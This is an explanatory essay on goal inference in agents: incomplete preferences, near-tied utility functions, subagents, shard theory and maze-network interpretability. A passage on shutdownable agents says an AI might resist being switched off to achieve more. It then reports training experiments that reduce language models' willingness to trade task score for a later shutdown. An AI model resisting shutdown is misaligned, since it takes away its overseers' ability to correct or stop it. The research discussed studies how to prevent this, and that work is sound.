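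Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, use a set of functions instead. Their theorem concerns lotteries, which are probability distributions over prizes, and it assumes that preferences are transitive. It also needs two standard conditions. *Independence* requires that if the agent likes p at least as much as q, it still does after someone mixes the same third lottery into both in the same proportion. *Continuity* requires that a preference which holds all along a converging series of lotteries also holds at the limit. If the set of prizes is compact, as every finite set is, then preferences meet these conditions exactly when there is a set 𝒰 of continuous utility functions such that

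$$p \succsim q \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}_p(u)\,\ge\,\mathbb{E}_q(u)\ \text{ for every } u\in\mathcal{U}$$

The symbol ≿ means "is at least as good as". In this *multi-utility representation*, if some functions in the set favour p and others favour q, the agent doesn't rank p against q. When preferences are complete, one function is enough and the theorem reduces to the classic one.

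The set is unique in a limited sense. Two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same larger set, which is formed by taking all weighted sums of a set's members with no negative weights, adding any constants, and including the limits.

For the robot with the two functions "apples" and "water", for example, counting apples in dozens while still counting water in litres doesn't change its preferences. In a weighted sum, that would change how much water an apple is worth, but this robot has no exchange rate between the two. Adding a third function, "apples plus water", doesn't change its preferences either, because if neither apples nor water decreases, their sum can't decrease.

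Replacing "water" with "apples plus water" does change the preferences. With the original pair of functions, the robot doesn't rank 10 apples and 10 litres of water against 12 apples and 9 litres, because the second option has more apples but less water. With the new pair, it prefers the second option, which scores higher on both functions, by 12 to 10 and by 21 to 20. Choices can therefore reveal the outermost functions, up to scale, but not how many others lie between them.

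### Which ties fit

A tie supports this view only if the tied functions agree on every preference the agent has and disagree about pairs it doesn't rank. Functions that differ only in scale fail this condition because they never disagree. A function that values apples and one that values water also fail it if apples and water are always found together, because the agent never has to choose between them.

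Suppose an observer logs 40 choices after the apples and water have been separated. In 20 of them, one option has more of both, and the robot always takes it. In the other 20, one option has more apples and the other more water, and the robot tosses a coin. Both functions, and any weighted sum of the two, predict the first 20 correctly and about half of the rest. The errors all fall in the second 20, including choices where one option offers far more than the other. If the robot had a single goal and chose noisily, the errors would cluster where the two options were almost equally good.

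But the coin tosses may not produce a near tie in the description lengths. Suppose, as before, that each function gives a probability of 0.8 to the choice it favours, and that "apples" is one bit shorter than "water". Each time the robot chooses apples over water, the apple function gains two bits on the other, and each time it chooses water, the apple function loses two. With 10 choices each way, the gap is one bit. With 12 for apples and 8 for water, it is nine bits, or odds of about 500 to 1 for a goal the robot doesn't have. After 20 choices, the gap is within three bits only about a third of the time. An observer who knows the full policy avoids this problem, because the policy includes the 50% probability of each choice.

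### The contract argument

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) credit the AI researcher Nate Soares with the objection that changed Wentworth's mind: an agent with incomplete preferences can do better, by its own standards, if it fills in the gaps. Their example is two people who share a pizza and value the toppings differently.

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
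|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

From time to time someone offers to swap John and David's pizza for another, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can't reach it by way of anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell call an agent's preferences *strongly incomplete* if it prefers B to A but doesn't rank some third option C against either. The small-improvement test checks for this pattern.

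John and David could sign a contract in which each gives up one veto. John would then allow a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David would allow a switch from anchovy to pepperoni. The contract may be unfair if one kind of offer comes up more often. Suppose that on 20 evenings out of 100 they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, and on the other 80 they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni.

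| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's total | John's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20 | 80 | 0 | 260 | 120 |
| Both give up a veto | 0 | 20 | 80 | 220 | 260 |
| John gives his up, David has a 1 in 4 chance of doing so (average) | 0 | 80 | 20 | 280 | 140 |

David loses 40 points under the plain contract. The randomised contract keeps the average number of anchovy pizzas at 80 and replaces 20 mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, so both gain. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such probabilities always exist when preferences are strongly incomplete. Once the vetoes are gone, one utility function can represent the pair's preferences, whatever the draw's result. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because the agent has an incentive to replace them.

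If this is right, incomplete preferences are a poor explanation of near ties in capable agents, because such agents should already have completed their preferences. Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as an intuitive sketch and list several weaknesses. The argument assumes that John and David expect the same offers. It also assumes, oddly, that they plan ahead when they sign the contract but judge each swap as if it were the last.

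### Replies to the contract argument

The philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to make AI systems safer prompted Wentworth and Lorell to write *Why Not Subagents?* Thornley replied in the comments that the trouble comes from the veto rule, and suggested the *Caprice Rule* instead. An agent following this rule never makes a series of trades if another available series would be at least as good on all its utility functions and better on one. It picks arbitrarily among the remaining series.

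If John and David know that anchovy can later become pepperoni, this rule forbids them from ending up with mushroom. They get the benefit of the contract without signing it, and they still don't rank anchovy against mushroom or pepperoni. In the 100-evening example, a plan that accepts all 20 anchovy offers and 20 of the 80 pepperoni offers gives both of them the same totals as the randomised contract.

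Wentworth answered that an agent that plans ahead may still not know which trades it will be offered. Thornley extended the rule to such cases by treating each choice as a lottery over where it might lead. With the utilities above, suppose John and David have mushroom, someone offers them anchovy, and there is a chance r of a later offer of pepperoni, which they would take. Accepting is worth 3 − r to David, which is always more than the 1 he gets from mushroom. It is worth 1 + 2r to John, compared with the 2 he gets from mushroom. If r is above one half, both gain and the rule requires them to accept. If r is 0.3, accepting is worth only 1.6 to John, so they may keep the mushroom.

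Another commenter thought that keeping the mushroom was still a mistake. Accepting the anchovy would have left them better off if the pepperoni offer came, and with something they don't rank below mushroom if it didn't. Thornley replied that this treats "unranked" as "at least as good", and he showed that an agent that always reasoned this way would have circular preferences. I think his logic is right, but I can easily sympathize with the commenter's regret.

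Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, formalized this kind of reply. Under his rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, the agent compares whole plans, including those it passed over earlier, and discards any that another plan beats. He proved that an agent can have incomplete preferences and, by following this rule, never take a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about what will happen.

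Petersen also asked whether such an agent would gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete. He argues that it wouldn't if it knows what choices may lie ahead. If options appear that it hadn't imagined, some gaps in its preferences can close, but he proved that others must remain. If the options fall into classes, so that the agent can compare any two within a class and none across classes, the number of options it chooses between arbitrarily will never fall below the number of classes.

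His example is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone the other way. Wentworth objected that the mule's preferences become complete, for every practical purpose, when it starts walking. Petersen replied that the mule might go for the water if offered the same choice again.

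For someone trying to infer goals, each is right about different evidence. An observer who arrives after the mule has set off will find one clear goal, hay, while one who can return it to the starting point many times will find that hay and water explain its behavior equally well.

These replies show that the contract argument depends on the agent judging trades one at a time, but they don't show that incomplete preferences will last. Thornley concedes that an agent has no particular reason to protect a gap in its preferences, since filling it wouldn't lead to any choice it now considers worse. He also accepts that a far-sighted designer, or a training process, might give a short-sighted agent complete preferences. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how advanced AI behaves, but he doesn't develop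 the point.

### Agents trained to lack a preference

An AI system might resist being switched off because it could achieve more by staying on. To address this, Thornley proposes training systems to have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. Experiments on this idea provide rare examples of agents whose designers deliberately gave them incomplete preferences.

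Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced the training method, and Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, applied it to larger systems. The agent goes through a series of runs that look identical to it. In run i, its reward is

$$\lambda^{\,n-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}$$

Here c is the agent's score on the task, m is the best score available at the run length it chose, n is the number of times it has already chosen that length, k is the number of lengths on offer, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent has chosen three long runs and one short one. A perfect long run then gets a reward of 0.9, and a perfect short run gets 1.11. Since the agent can't tell which lengths it chose before, its best policy is to choose each length half the time and do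 as well as it can on the task.

Cullen and colleagues first trained agents to collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. They measured how evenly each agent chose between episode lengths, on a scale from 0 (always the same length) to 1 (an even split). Agents with an ordinary reward scored 0, while those with the new reward scored about 0.75 and 0.77, depending on the learning algorithm. The new-reward agents also collected a larger share of the coins available at the length they chose, 74% compared with 67% and 64% for the ordinary-reward agents.

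The researchers then trained four language models on 2,048 written choices. In one choice, the model could shut down early and deliver an analysis scoring 5 or 3, or shut down later and deliver one scoring 9 or 7. They wanted the models to choose the 5 and the 9 equally often. On 500 new prompts from unfamiliar kinds of task, the trained models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for evenness and almost never chose the weaker work. Models trained with an ordinary reward scored at most 0.06. These figures come from a rerun in October 2026, after the researchers found that the order of the options had influenced some of their earlier results.

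An indifferent model that cared about the score would always take a 9 over a 5. These models often took the 5, so they pass a demanding version of the small-improvement test. A stricter version would raise one score in a single prompt by a point and check that the split stayed the same.

A further test measured whether the models would accept lower scores to change the chance of a late shutdown. In one prompt, a model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown with a score of 3 and a 35% chance of a late one with a score of 9, for an average of 5.1. It can raise the chance of the late shutdown to 75%, but the scores then fall to 1 and 7. The average rises to 5.5, even though the score is lower for both shutdown times. A model that maximises its average score should accept the change, and one with no preference between early and late shutdown should refuse. The table gives the percentage of answers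 in which the model accepted.

| Model | Ordinary reward | New reward | Ordinary reward, small gain | New reward, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

The training moved all four models in the intended direction, but each still paid most of the time on the main test. They had learned to choose evenly between guaranteed outcomes, and this carried over only partly to gambles.

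Random noise doesn't seem to explain the change. When paying improved the work at one length or both, the trained models still paid in at least 94% of answers, and when it lowered the average score as well, they paid in at most 8%. Noise alone would push choices towards 50%, but two of the models went below that on the small-gain test. Cullen and colleagues made an untrained Qwen model more random, and its answers barely changed, though they couldn't make it as random as the trained one.

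The results also give Wentworth and Lorell some support. The models had little gap between run lengths to begin with, and almost none after ordinary training. A gap also lowers the average score. In the example with scores of 5 and 9, a model that always works longer averages 9, while one that splits evenly averages 7. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that technical solutions of this kind greatly reduce performance. A developer who rewards only the score will therefore tend to train the gap away.

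Even in these models, whether preferences are incomplete depends on what a utility function may take into account. If it can depend only on run length and score, no single function fits, since the models split evenly between a 5 and a 9 and would also split evenly between a 6 and a 9. But a function of the whole history can include the options that were available. One such function is the score divided by the best score available at that length, which is the c/m in the reward. It equals 1 for both the best short run and the best long run, even if the best available score at either length rises, and it also assigns a higher value to not paying in the shutdown test. An observer who allows functions like this one can describe the ideal trained model as having a single goal and being indifferent about when it shuts down.

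## The view that a near tie shows subagents or context-dependent values

Suppose the gathering robot's designers built it from two modules, one that seeks apples and one that seeks water. A light sensor gives the apple module control by day and the water module control by night. Both tied utility functions then describe working parts of the robot, and neither alone is its real goal.

This kind of robot leaves a recognisable pattern in a record of its choices. Suppose an observer logs 20 choices between apples and water by day and 20 by night, and each utility function again assigns a probability of 0.8 to the option it ranks higher. "Apples" predicts every daytime choice correctly and every night-time choice incorrectly, and "water" does the reverse, so their total description lengths differ by only one bit. Each function would also be wrong about half the time for a robot that tossed coins,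 but the errors would be scattered over day and night. As with the coin-tossing robot, an uneven log would end the near tie. With 25 daytime choices and 15 at night, "apples" would lead by 21 bits.

### A committee on paper and a committee inside

Wentworth's pizza committee only describes behaviour. The subagent view makes the further claim that the members exist as parts of the system.

A near tie in goal scores can't show that a robot has two modules, because Kosoy's measure depends only on the robot's policy. Engineers could record what the two-module robot does in every situation and store the results in a table. A second robot that looked up its actions in this table would have no modules, but it would have the same policy and therefore the same goal scores.

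Having two modules doesn't guarantee a near tie either. If a controller added their ratings and counted an apple as worth two litres of water, the robot would act as though it had one goal, much as Kosoy suggests that several agents may act as one. To find out whether the modules exist, a researcher has to look inside the system or study how training shaped it.

### Shard theory

In 2022, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed *shard theory*, mainly to explain how people come to have values. A shard is a context-dependent influence on decisions. In one of their examples, a baby happens to grab a pouch of juice and drink from it. The baby's reward system responds, and learning strengthens the brain activity that came just before, including the activity involved in recognising a pouch. This makes the baby more likely to reach for a pouch the next time it sees one. Once the baby knows more about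 the world, the same influence can favour longer plans, such as crawling to the room where the pouches are.

Reward strengthens only the influences on behavior that were active at the time. If a child gets juice in the kitchen and praise in the living room, the influences strengthened in each room may never merge into one goal that applies everywhere. An observer in the kitchen would conclude that the child wants juice, and an observer in the living room would conclude that the child wants approval. Someone who watched both rooms might find the two goals nearly tied as explanations of the child's behavior.

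Turner and Pope picture simultaneously active shards as bidding for plans. Neuroscientists have described the brain of the lamprey, a parasitic fish, in similar terms. Separate regions handle behaviours such as hunting and fleeing, and each sends a signal whose strength depends on the circumstances. The striatum lets the strongest signal through.

The LessWrong wiki entry *shard theory* suggests that shards in a large network may be sophisticated enough to be modelled as negotiating with one another, which might explain why people act against their own better judgement. But a shard that becomes active at the sight of juice doesn't need to represent other shards, let alone negotiate with them. Shard theory also has no agreed definition of what counts as a shard in a brain or a network, so it is hard to test.

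### The mouse, the cheese and the corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran the main early test in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They studied a neural network with 3.5 million parameters that steers a simulated mouse through mazes. Langosco and colleagues had trained it on 100,000 randomly generated mazes, with a reward of 10 whenever the mouse reached a piece of cheese. The cheese was always within the top right 5 × 5 squares, so "find the cheese" and "go to the top right" were almost equally good descriptions of what the network had learned.

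Mini and colleagues then looked at mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. These mazes have no loops, so there is one direct route to the cheese and one to the corner. The two routes split at the *decision square*. They ran the network in 10,000 mazes and excluded those with no decision square or with the cheese in its usual region. In the remaining 5,239, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. When it didn't, it often went to the top right instead. In one maze, the network steers the mouse to the corner even from a point only three squares from the cheese.

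If the mouse chose between the two at random, no feature of the maze would help to predict its choice. Someone who always guessed "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model was right 82.4% of the time on mazes it hadn't seen, which removes nearly two-fifths of the errors. It used three distances:

- from the cheese to the top right corner, in a straight line
- from the decision square to the cheese, in a straight line
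- from the decision square to the cheese, on foot

The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when these distances were short. Straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the mouse's choice even after the researchers had accounted for walking distance, as if the sight of nearby cheese made the mouse want it more. The researchers had predicted this effect from shard theory. An agent that simply wanted cheese as soon as possible would care only about walking distance. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, however, straight-line distance didn't help predict the choice in some of the analyses.

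Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network. About halfway through, it has 128 *channels*, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that change with the network's input. In eleven of them, the high numbers visibly follow the cheese around the maze. The researchers replaced the numbers in these channels with numbers from another maze and checked whether the most likely move at the decision square changed. The move changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

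They could even redirect the mouse by setting one number, out of 32,768, to a high value. The mouse then often headed for the matching spot in the maze, especially if the spot was near the route to the top right. They measured this with a kind of average of the step probabilities along the direct route to the chosen spot. On 13 × 13 mazes, this average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

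In another experiment, Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activity in a maze with and without cheese, and called the difference a *cheese vector*. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner made the mouse more likely to go there. Both edits worked at the same time without interfering with each other, which suggests that cheese-seeking and corner-seeking use partly separate mechanisms. However, adding the cheese vector or subtracting the corner vector had no effect.

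The edits are weaker evidence for subagents than they may seem. A mouse that wanted only cheese would also need to track where the cheese is, and a researcher who changed that information could send the mouse to the wrong place. The better evidence for more than one goal is that the mouse goes to the corner instead of the cheese in circumstances an observer can partly predict.

### What later work found

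The researchers had expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal, and at first they dismissed other behaviour as exceptional. In an online post with the same title as the paper, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, they call this a mistake and say that the network's goals are richer than those two. They also report that four distances predicted the mouse's choice 83.3% of the time, compared with 69.1% for always guessing "cheese". One of the four had the opposite effect from what they expected, and they couldn't explain why. The mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when the decision square was farther from the corner.

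"Go to the top right" is a rough summary as well. In a maze with no walls and no cheese, the same network steers the mouse towards that corner only near the edges and has no clear direction in the middle. Adding cheese changes the mouse's moves mostly when it is close to the cheese. This fits the idea that the influence depends on context, but it makes the corner look less like a goal.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* examines a later layer of the network, where many channels correspond to directions. When the numbers in channel 121 add up to more than 30, the mouse almost always goes up. The table shows what happened at decision squares in two sets of 1,000 mazes where the total was that high.

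| Position of the cheese | Mouse goes up | Up leads to the cheese | Up leads to the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual region | 99.7% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Elsewhere | 95.1% | 39.1% | 60.9% |

Switching the channel off in another 1,000 mazes, all with the cheese at the bottom right, raised how often the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. The essay suggests that many components each push for a direction, that the final layers add up the pushes, and that the mouse moves in the direction with the largest total. A commenter recognised this as shard theory. But "go up" isn't a goal, and the same channel can take the mouse to the cheese or to the corner. At this stage, the network seems to be divided by direction, with no clear cheese-seeking or corner-seeking part.

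Some readers thought the network was too weak for us to learn much from it about more capable agents. One predicted that as performance improves, "it wants cheese" will become a simpler and more accurate description than a collection of shards. Kosoy similarly expects near ties to shrink as ability grows.

The essay also includes a guess that the mouse first learned to go to the corner and never completely lost the habit when it learned about cheese. Brown and Young (2026) tested a similar idea in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 maze agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black diamond. Twelve agents had one goal throughout, and the other 96 trained on one goal and then on a second. They then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, with 100 runs for each of 276 pairs.

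Agents that had trained in two stages still valued features of their first goal, even when the second goal didn't share them. A simplified version of Brown and Young's model shows how this could happen. Suppose an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training raises the current goal's value to 4 by raising both feature values equally. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If the agent then trains on a red diamond, red starts at 2, so training only raises red to 3 and diamond to 1. The agent now values a red cross at 5 and a red diamond at 4, although its latest training rewarded it only for reaching the diamond.

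However, the agents' preferences were also fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score, with a larger difference between two scores meaning a more reliable preference. Under this scoring, an agent that chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time should choose A over C about 88% of the time. When Brown and Young fitted such scores to only some of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would favour in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

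So training left several influences behind, as shard theory suggests, but they mostly added up to one ranking, which a single utility function could represent. But the experiment wasn't a good test of whether the influences depend on distance, because it averaged the results for each pair of objects over many mazes. It also used only one kind of network and one training method.

### Coalitional agency

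Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher, has proposed a broader theory called *coalitional agency*. In this theory, an agent consists of subagents that cooperate and compete, and each subagent consists of smaller ones. Marvin Minsky proposed a similar idea in *The Society of Mind* (1986). Ngo wants a theory that applies at every scale, from the drives within a person to companies and countries.

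The standard account of how subagents settle their conflicts is that the group maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Ngo objects with the example of Alice and Bob, who both want as much cake as possible and value each extra cake as much as the last. Whoever's utility has the larger weight gets all the cake, and if the weights are equal, every way of dividing the cake scores the same. Ngo prefers rules that members have a reason to follow honestly, such as letting one person cut the cake and the other choose. In a more elaborate sketch, subagents bet on predictions, bid for control of actions and vote on values.

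Some of the simpler rules on Ngo's list would produce near ties. One rule gives each subagent sole charge of one kind of decision, so a robot might gather apples by day and water by night. Another picks a subagent at random for each decision, so a robot might seem to choose between apples and water at random. No fixed weighted sum of apples and water would predict either robot's choices well, so an observer could find that the two goals are nearly tied and that no combination of them does better.

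The cake example is less damaging to weighted sums if each extra cake matters less than the last. If each person's utility is the square root of the number of cakes they have, the total for ten cakes is 4.47 when two people share equally and 3.16 when one person gets everything. One critic added that two agents who bargain well should reach a deal that can't be improved for both of them, and argued that this leads them to merge into an agent with one utility function. Ngo objects that bargainers can lie about what they want, and that someone who learns they will get no cake has a reason to break the deal. These are good reasons to expect people to reject a weighted sum, but they apply to the parts of a neural network only if those parts can deceive or defect.

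### When every subagent can gain

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) formalise part of this theory in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a subagent as a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes, with higher probabilities for the outcomes it favours. Its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of that outcome's probability. They chose the logarithm because developers train language models to maximise the log probability of text.

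They compare two ways of combining subagents P₁, P₂ and so on, with weights β that add up to 1:

$$P_{\text{lin}}(o)=\sum_i \beta_i P_i(o), \qquad P_{\log}(o)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

*Linear pooling* takes the weighted average of the probabilities, which amounts to drawing a subagent at random and letting it decide. *Logarithmic pooling* raises each probability to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, and Z rescales the products to add up to 1. This is equivalent to averaging the subagents' utilities and turning the average back into probabilities.

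A subagent gains from joining if its average utility is higher under the pooled distribution P than under its own:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log P_i] \;>\; \mathbb{E}_{P_i}[\log P_i]$$

In the following example, a robot can end up with apples only, water only or both. The two subagents have equal weights.

| Distribution | Apples only | Water only | Both | Average utility for the apple subagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
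| Apple subagent | 8% | 2% | 90% | −0.375 |
| Water subagent | 2% | 8% | 90% | −0.458 |
| Linear pool | 5% | 5% | 90% | −0.417 |
| Logarithmic pool | 4.1% | 4.1% | 91.8% | −0.360 |

The apple subagent loses under linear pooling and gains under logarithmic pooling. The example is symmetrical, so the same is true of the water subagent. Logarithmic pooling helps both by raising the probability of the outcome they both like best.

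Lee and colleagues prove that no subagent can gain from linear pooling unless another loses, however many outcomes there are. Logarithmic pooling has the same problem when two subagents with different probabilities face only two outcomes. For example, if one gives apples a probability of 60% and the other 80%, equal weights produce a pool of about 71%. Both prefer apples, so the first gains but the second loses.

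With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can make any number of subagents better off. But some subagents are so incompatible that at least one loses, whatever positive weights they are given. If a pooled distribution can be split into subagents that all benefit, so can any distribution close enough to it. A subagent can still gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses.

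### Invented subagents

The main objection to this view is that we can divide any behaviour into subagents. Lee and colleagues prove a version of this themselves. If a distribution gives every outcome some probability, we can write it as the logarithmic pool of any number of distinct subagents.

Suppose the robot goes for apples 50% of the time, goes for water 30% of the time and stands still 20% of the time. We can describe it as two subagents with equal weights. We invent the first, a lazy subagent that stands still 80% of the time and does each of the other things 10% of the time. To find the other, we square the robot's probabilities, divide them by the lazy subagent's and rescale the results to sum to 100%. The second subagent goes for apples about 72.5% of the time, goes for water 26% of the time and stands still 1.5% of the time. Pooling the two reproduces the robot's probabilities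 exactly, even though we made up the lazy subagent without looking inside the robot.

One possible safeguard is to accept a split only if every subagent gains. This rules out the lazy subagent, whose average utility is −0.64 on its own and −1.89 in the pool. It doesn't always rule out trivial duplication, although Lee and colleagues say that subagents that are only slight variations on the whole can't all gain. Suppose one subagent gives 5.5% to apples only, 4.5% to water only and 90% to both, and the other swaps the first two numbers. Each is within about half a percentage point of the pool, and each gains about 0.0003, which is enough to pass the test.

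The same test can reject parts that might be real. At a decision square, the mouse has roughly two options, the cheese and the corner. If we describe it as two subagents that give those options different probabilities, the theorem for two outcomes implies that they can't both gain, so they fail the test. But real parts of a system can conflict, and Ngo developed coalitional agency largely to account for this.

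Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their subagents don't have to match any particular circuit or persona in a trained model. Their theorems concern committees as descriptions, and a description can be mathematically sound even if the network has no such parts.

A better safeguard is to require the proposed parts to predict something the researcher didn't use to define them, which the lazy subagent doesn't do. Brown and Young point out that a large enough set of hidden variables can trivially reproduce an agent's behaviour, since it could include all 4.8 million parameters of the agent's network. They therefore allow only ten variables, one for each colour and shape. Their model also has 57 settings, which are the same for every agent. When they fitted these settings using only agents with one stage of training, the model also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages.

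Editing a network provides another check. If cheese-seeking is a separate part, removing it should leave corner-seeking intact. This roughly holds halfway through the maze network, where subtracting the cheese vector usually makes the mouse ignore the cheese and head for the top right. It holds less well in the later layer, where switching off channel 121 weakens the push upwards whether the cheese or the corner lies that way.

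## The view that nothing decides between the tied goals

Suppose an observer knows what the gathering robot would do in every situation and has a measure with no known fault, and apples still score 150 and water 149. On the fourth view, the observer may have nothing left to find out. Both goals summarise the robot's behaviour well, and there may be no answer to which one it really has. The measure is correct to score both highly. The robot doesn't have to contain two goals, because a summary of behaviour need not match any part of the system.

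### Goals as compressed descriptions

This view owes most to Daniel Dennett, who also described the intentional stance. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett asked when a pattern is really present in data. His example is a picture of 900 dots in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, except that random noise has changed some of them. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but sending the rule plus a list of exceptions takes fewer. If any such description takes fewer than 900 bits, Dennett counts the pattern as real, whether or not anyone has noticed it.

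He thinks goals compress behaviour in the same way. A chess computer could be built from cells on a huge grid, which switch on and off by one simple rule. Predicting its next move cell by cell would mean tracking trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who assumes that the computer is trying to win can often guess the move in their head. The guess will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly, but it takes far less work.

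Two people can compress the same data differently. In Dennett's story, Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown finds further regularities in what Jones calls noise. The table adds invented lengths for their patterns and assumed error rates of about 25% of the dots for Jones and 5% for Brown.

| Description | Pattern, in bits | Exceptions, in bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
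| Dot by dot | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Jones | 30 | 730 | 760 |
| Brown | 500 | 258 | 758 |

Both pattern descriptions beat the dot-by-dot description, and they nearly tie. Dennett says a person using either one could get rich by betting on the next dot, as long as they allowed for its error rate. He contrasts this with astrology, where people have made money by selling the patterns but never by betting on them.

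The goal score involves a similar trade. Suppose the goal "keep the basket full" takes 12 bits, and a sloppier 161-bit policy that sometimes picks up stones fills the basket just as well as the robot does. This goal scores 161 − 12 = 149, one less than "apples". It is 18 bits shorter than "apples", but it leaves 19 bits of the robot's policy unexplained, much as Jones leaves the noise unexplained.

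When the rivals differ in accuracy, though, more data will usually break the tie. In a picture with 9,000 dots and the same error rates, Jones would need 7,332 bits and Brown 3,078. Jones could still say that his pattern is easier to use and lets him place more bets, and Dennett takes this seriously. But description length doesn't measure the effort of making a prediction, so Brown's pattern still does better in bits.

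### Rivals that are equally accurate

In Dennett's more difficult case, Brown and Jones each have an account of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. The accounts mostly agree, but they sometimes lead to different predictions, even about whether she will kill herself. When they differ, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is. Neither can find a pattern in these results that would improve his account.

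Dennett concludes that both accounts could describe real patterns, with no deeper fact to make one of them correct. If Ella does kill herself, as Brown predicted, Jones can treat this as noise, just as Brown did when his prediction that she would order steak failed. An account can still be plainly wrong, and one sign of this is that its defender needs increasingly far-fetched excuses, such as that Ella mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates.

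This kind of tie can persist with more data. Suppose that out of 100 yes-or-no predictions, Brown and Jones are both right on 80 and both wrong on 10, and each alone is right on 5 of the other 10. Each is right 85 times, so each needs about 61 bits to encode what Ella did. With 1,000 predictions at the same rates, each would need about 610 bits.

But a third observer could do better by using both accounts. If she gave their shared predictions a probability of 89% and treated each disagreement as a coin toss, she would need only 55 bits per 100 predictions. If the second account takes 30 bits to write down, using it saves bits overall after a little over 500 predictions. Dennett could reply that her method doesn't tell us what Ella wants when the accounts disagree. That is true, but the saving is still a reason not to choose one account and ignore the other.

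### Translation and temperature

The idea that nothing decides between two interpretations comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine. In *Word and Object* (1960), he argued that two translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers of a language are disposed to say and still give their sentences different meanings. He thought that no further fact would make one manual right, and called this the *indeterminacy of translation*.

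Donald Davidson accepted much of Quine's thesis but found it less alarming. Davidson (2001), *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, uses the example "Rome is a city in Italy". Suppose we take "Rome" to refer to the area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to apply to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. The sentence is then true in exactly the same circumstances as on the normal reading. Davidson thinks both schemes are correct, provided that we stick to one, since reinterpreting only "Rome" would make the sentence false.

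He compares the two schemes to temperature scales. Air at 0° Celsius is also at 32° Fahrenheit. Temperature is still real, and the two thermometers can both be right. The formula F = 1.8C + 32 converts any Celsius reading to Fahrenheit.

The comparison with Celsius and Fahrenheit fits "apples" and "twice the apples, plus 7" exactly, but such pairs don't count as near ties. No formula of this kind converts apples into water, and a robot can end up on a different hill depending on which of the two it is seeking. Dennett rejects the comparison for this reason. Two accounts of a person may predict different actions, whereas converting a forecast from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the weather it predicts.

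Davidson replied that predictions are a distraction, because we can't predict anything from a list of someone's beliefs and desires until we add a theory of how people act on them. Two observers could therefore share a list and still make different predictions. This reply is less convincing for utility functions, because the theory is already fixed as the agent picking whatever has the highest expected utility. With the same theory and the same beliefs about the hills, the goals "apples" and "water" lead to different predictions about the agent's trips.

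However, if the goals predict different trips, someone can take the robot to the hills and watch. If that would break the tie, the observer just hasn't seen enough. Quine's rival manuals, by contrast, fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, so listening for longer wouldn't help. The claim that nothing decides between two goals is plausible only if they remain tied when the observer knows the full policy.

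### When both observers know every action

A footnote in Dennett's paper describes how two observers who know a machine's full policy could still disagree. They agree on everything the machine will do, but they think it is carrying out different programs. Both think it sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which of its actions are errors. Dennett thinks the question of which program it is really running has no answer.

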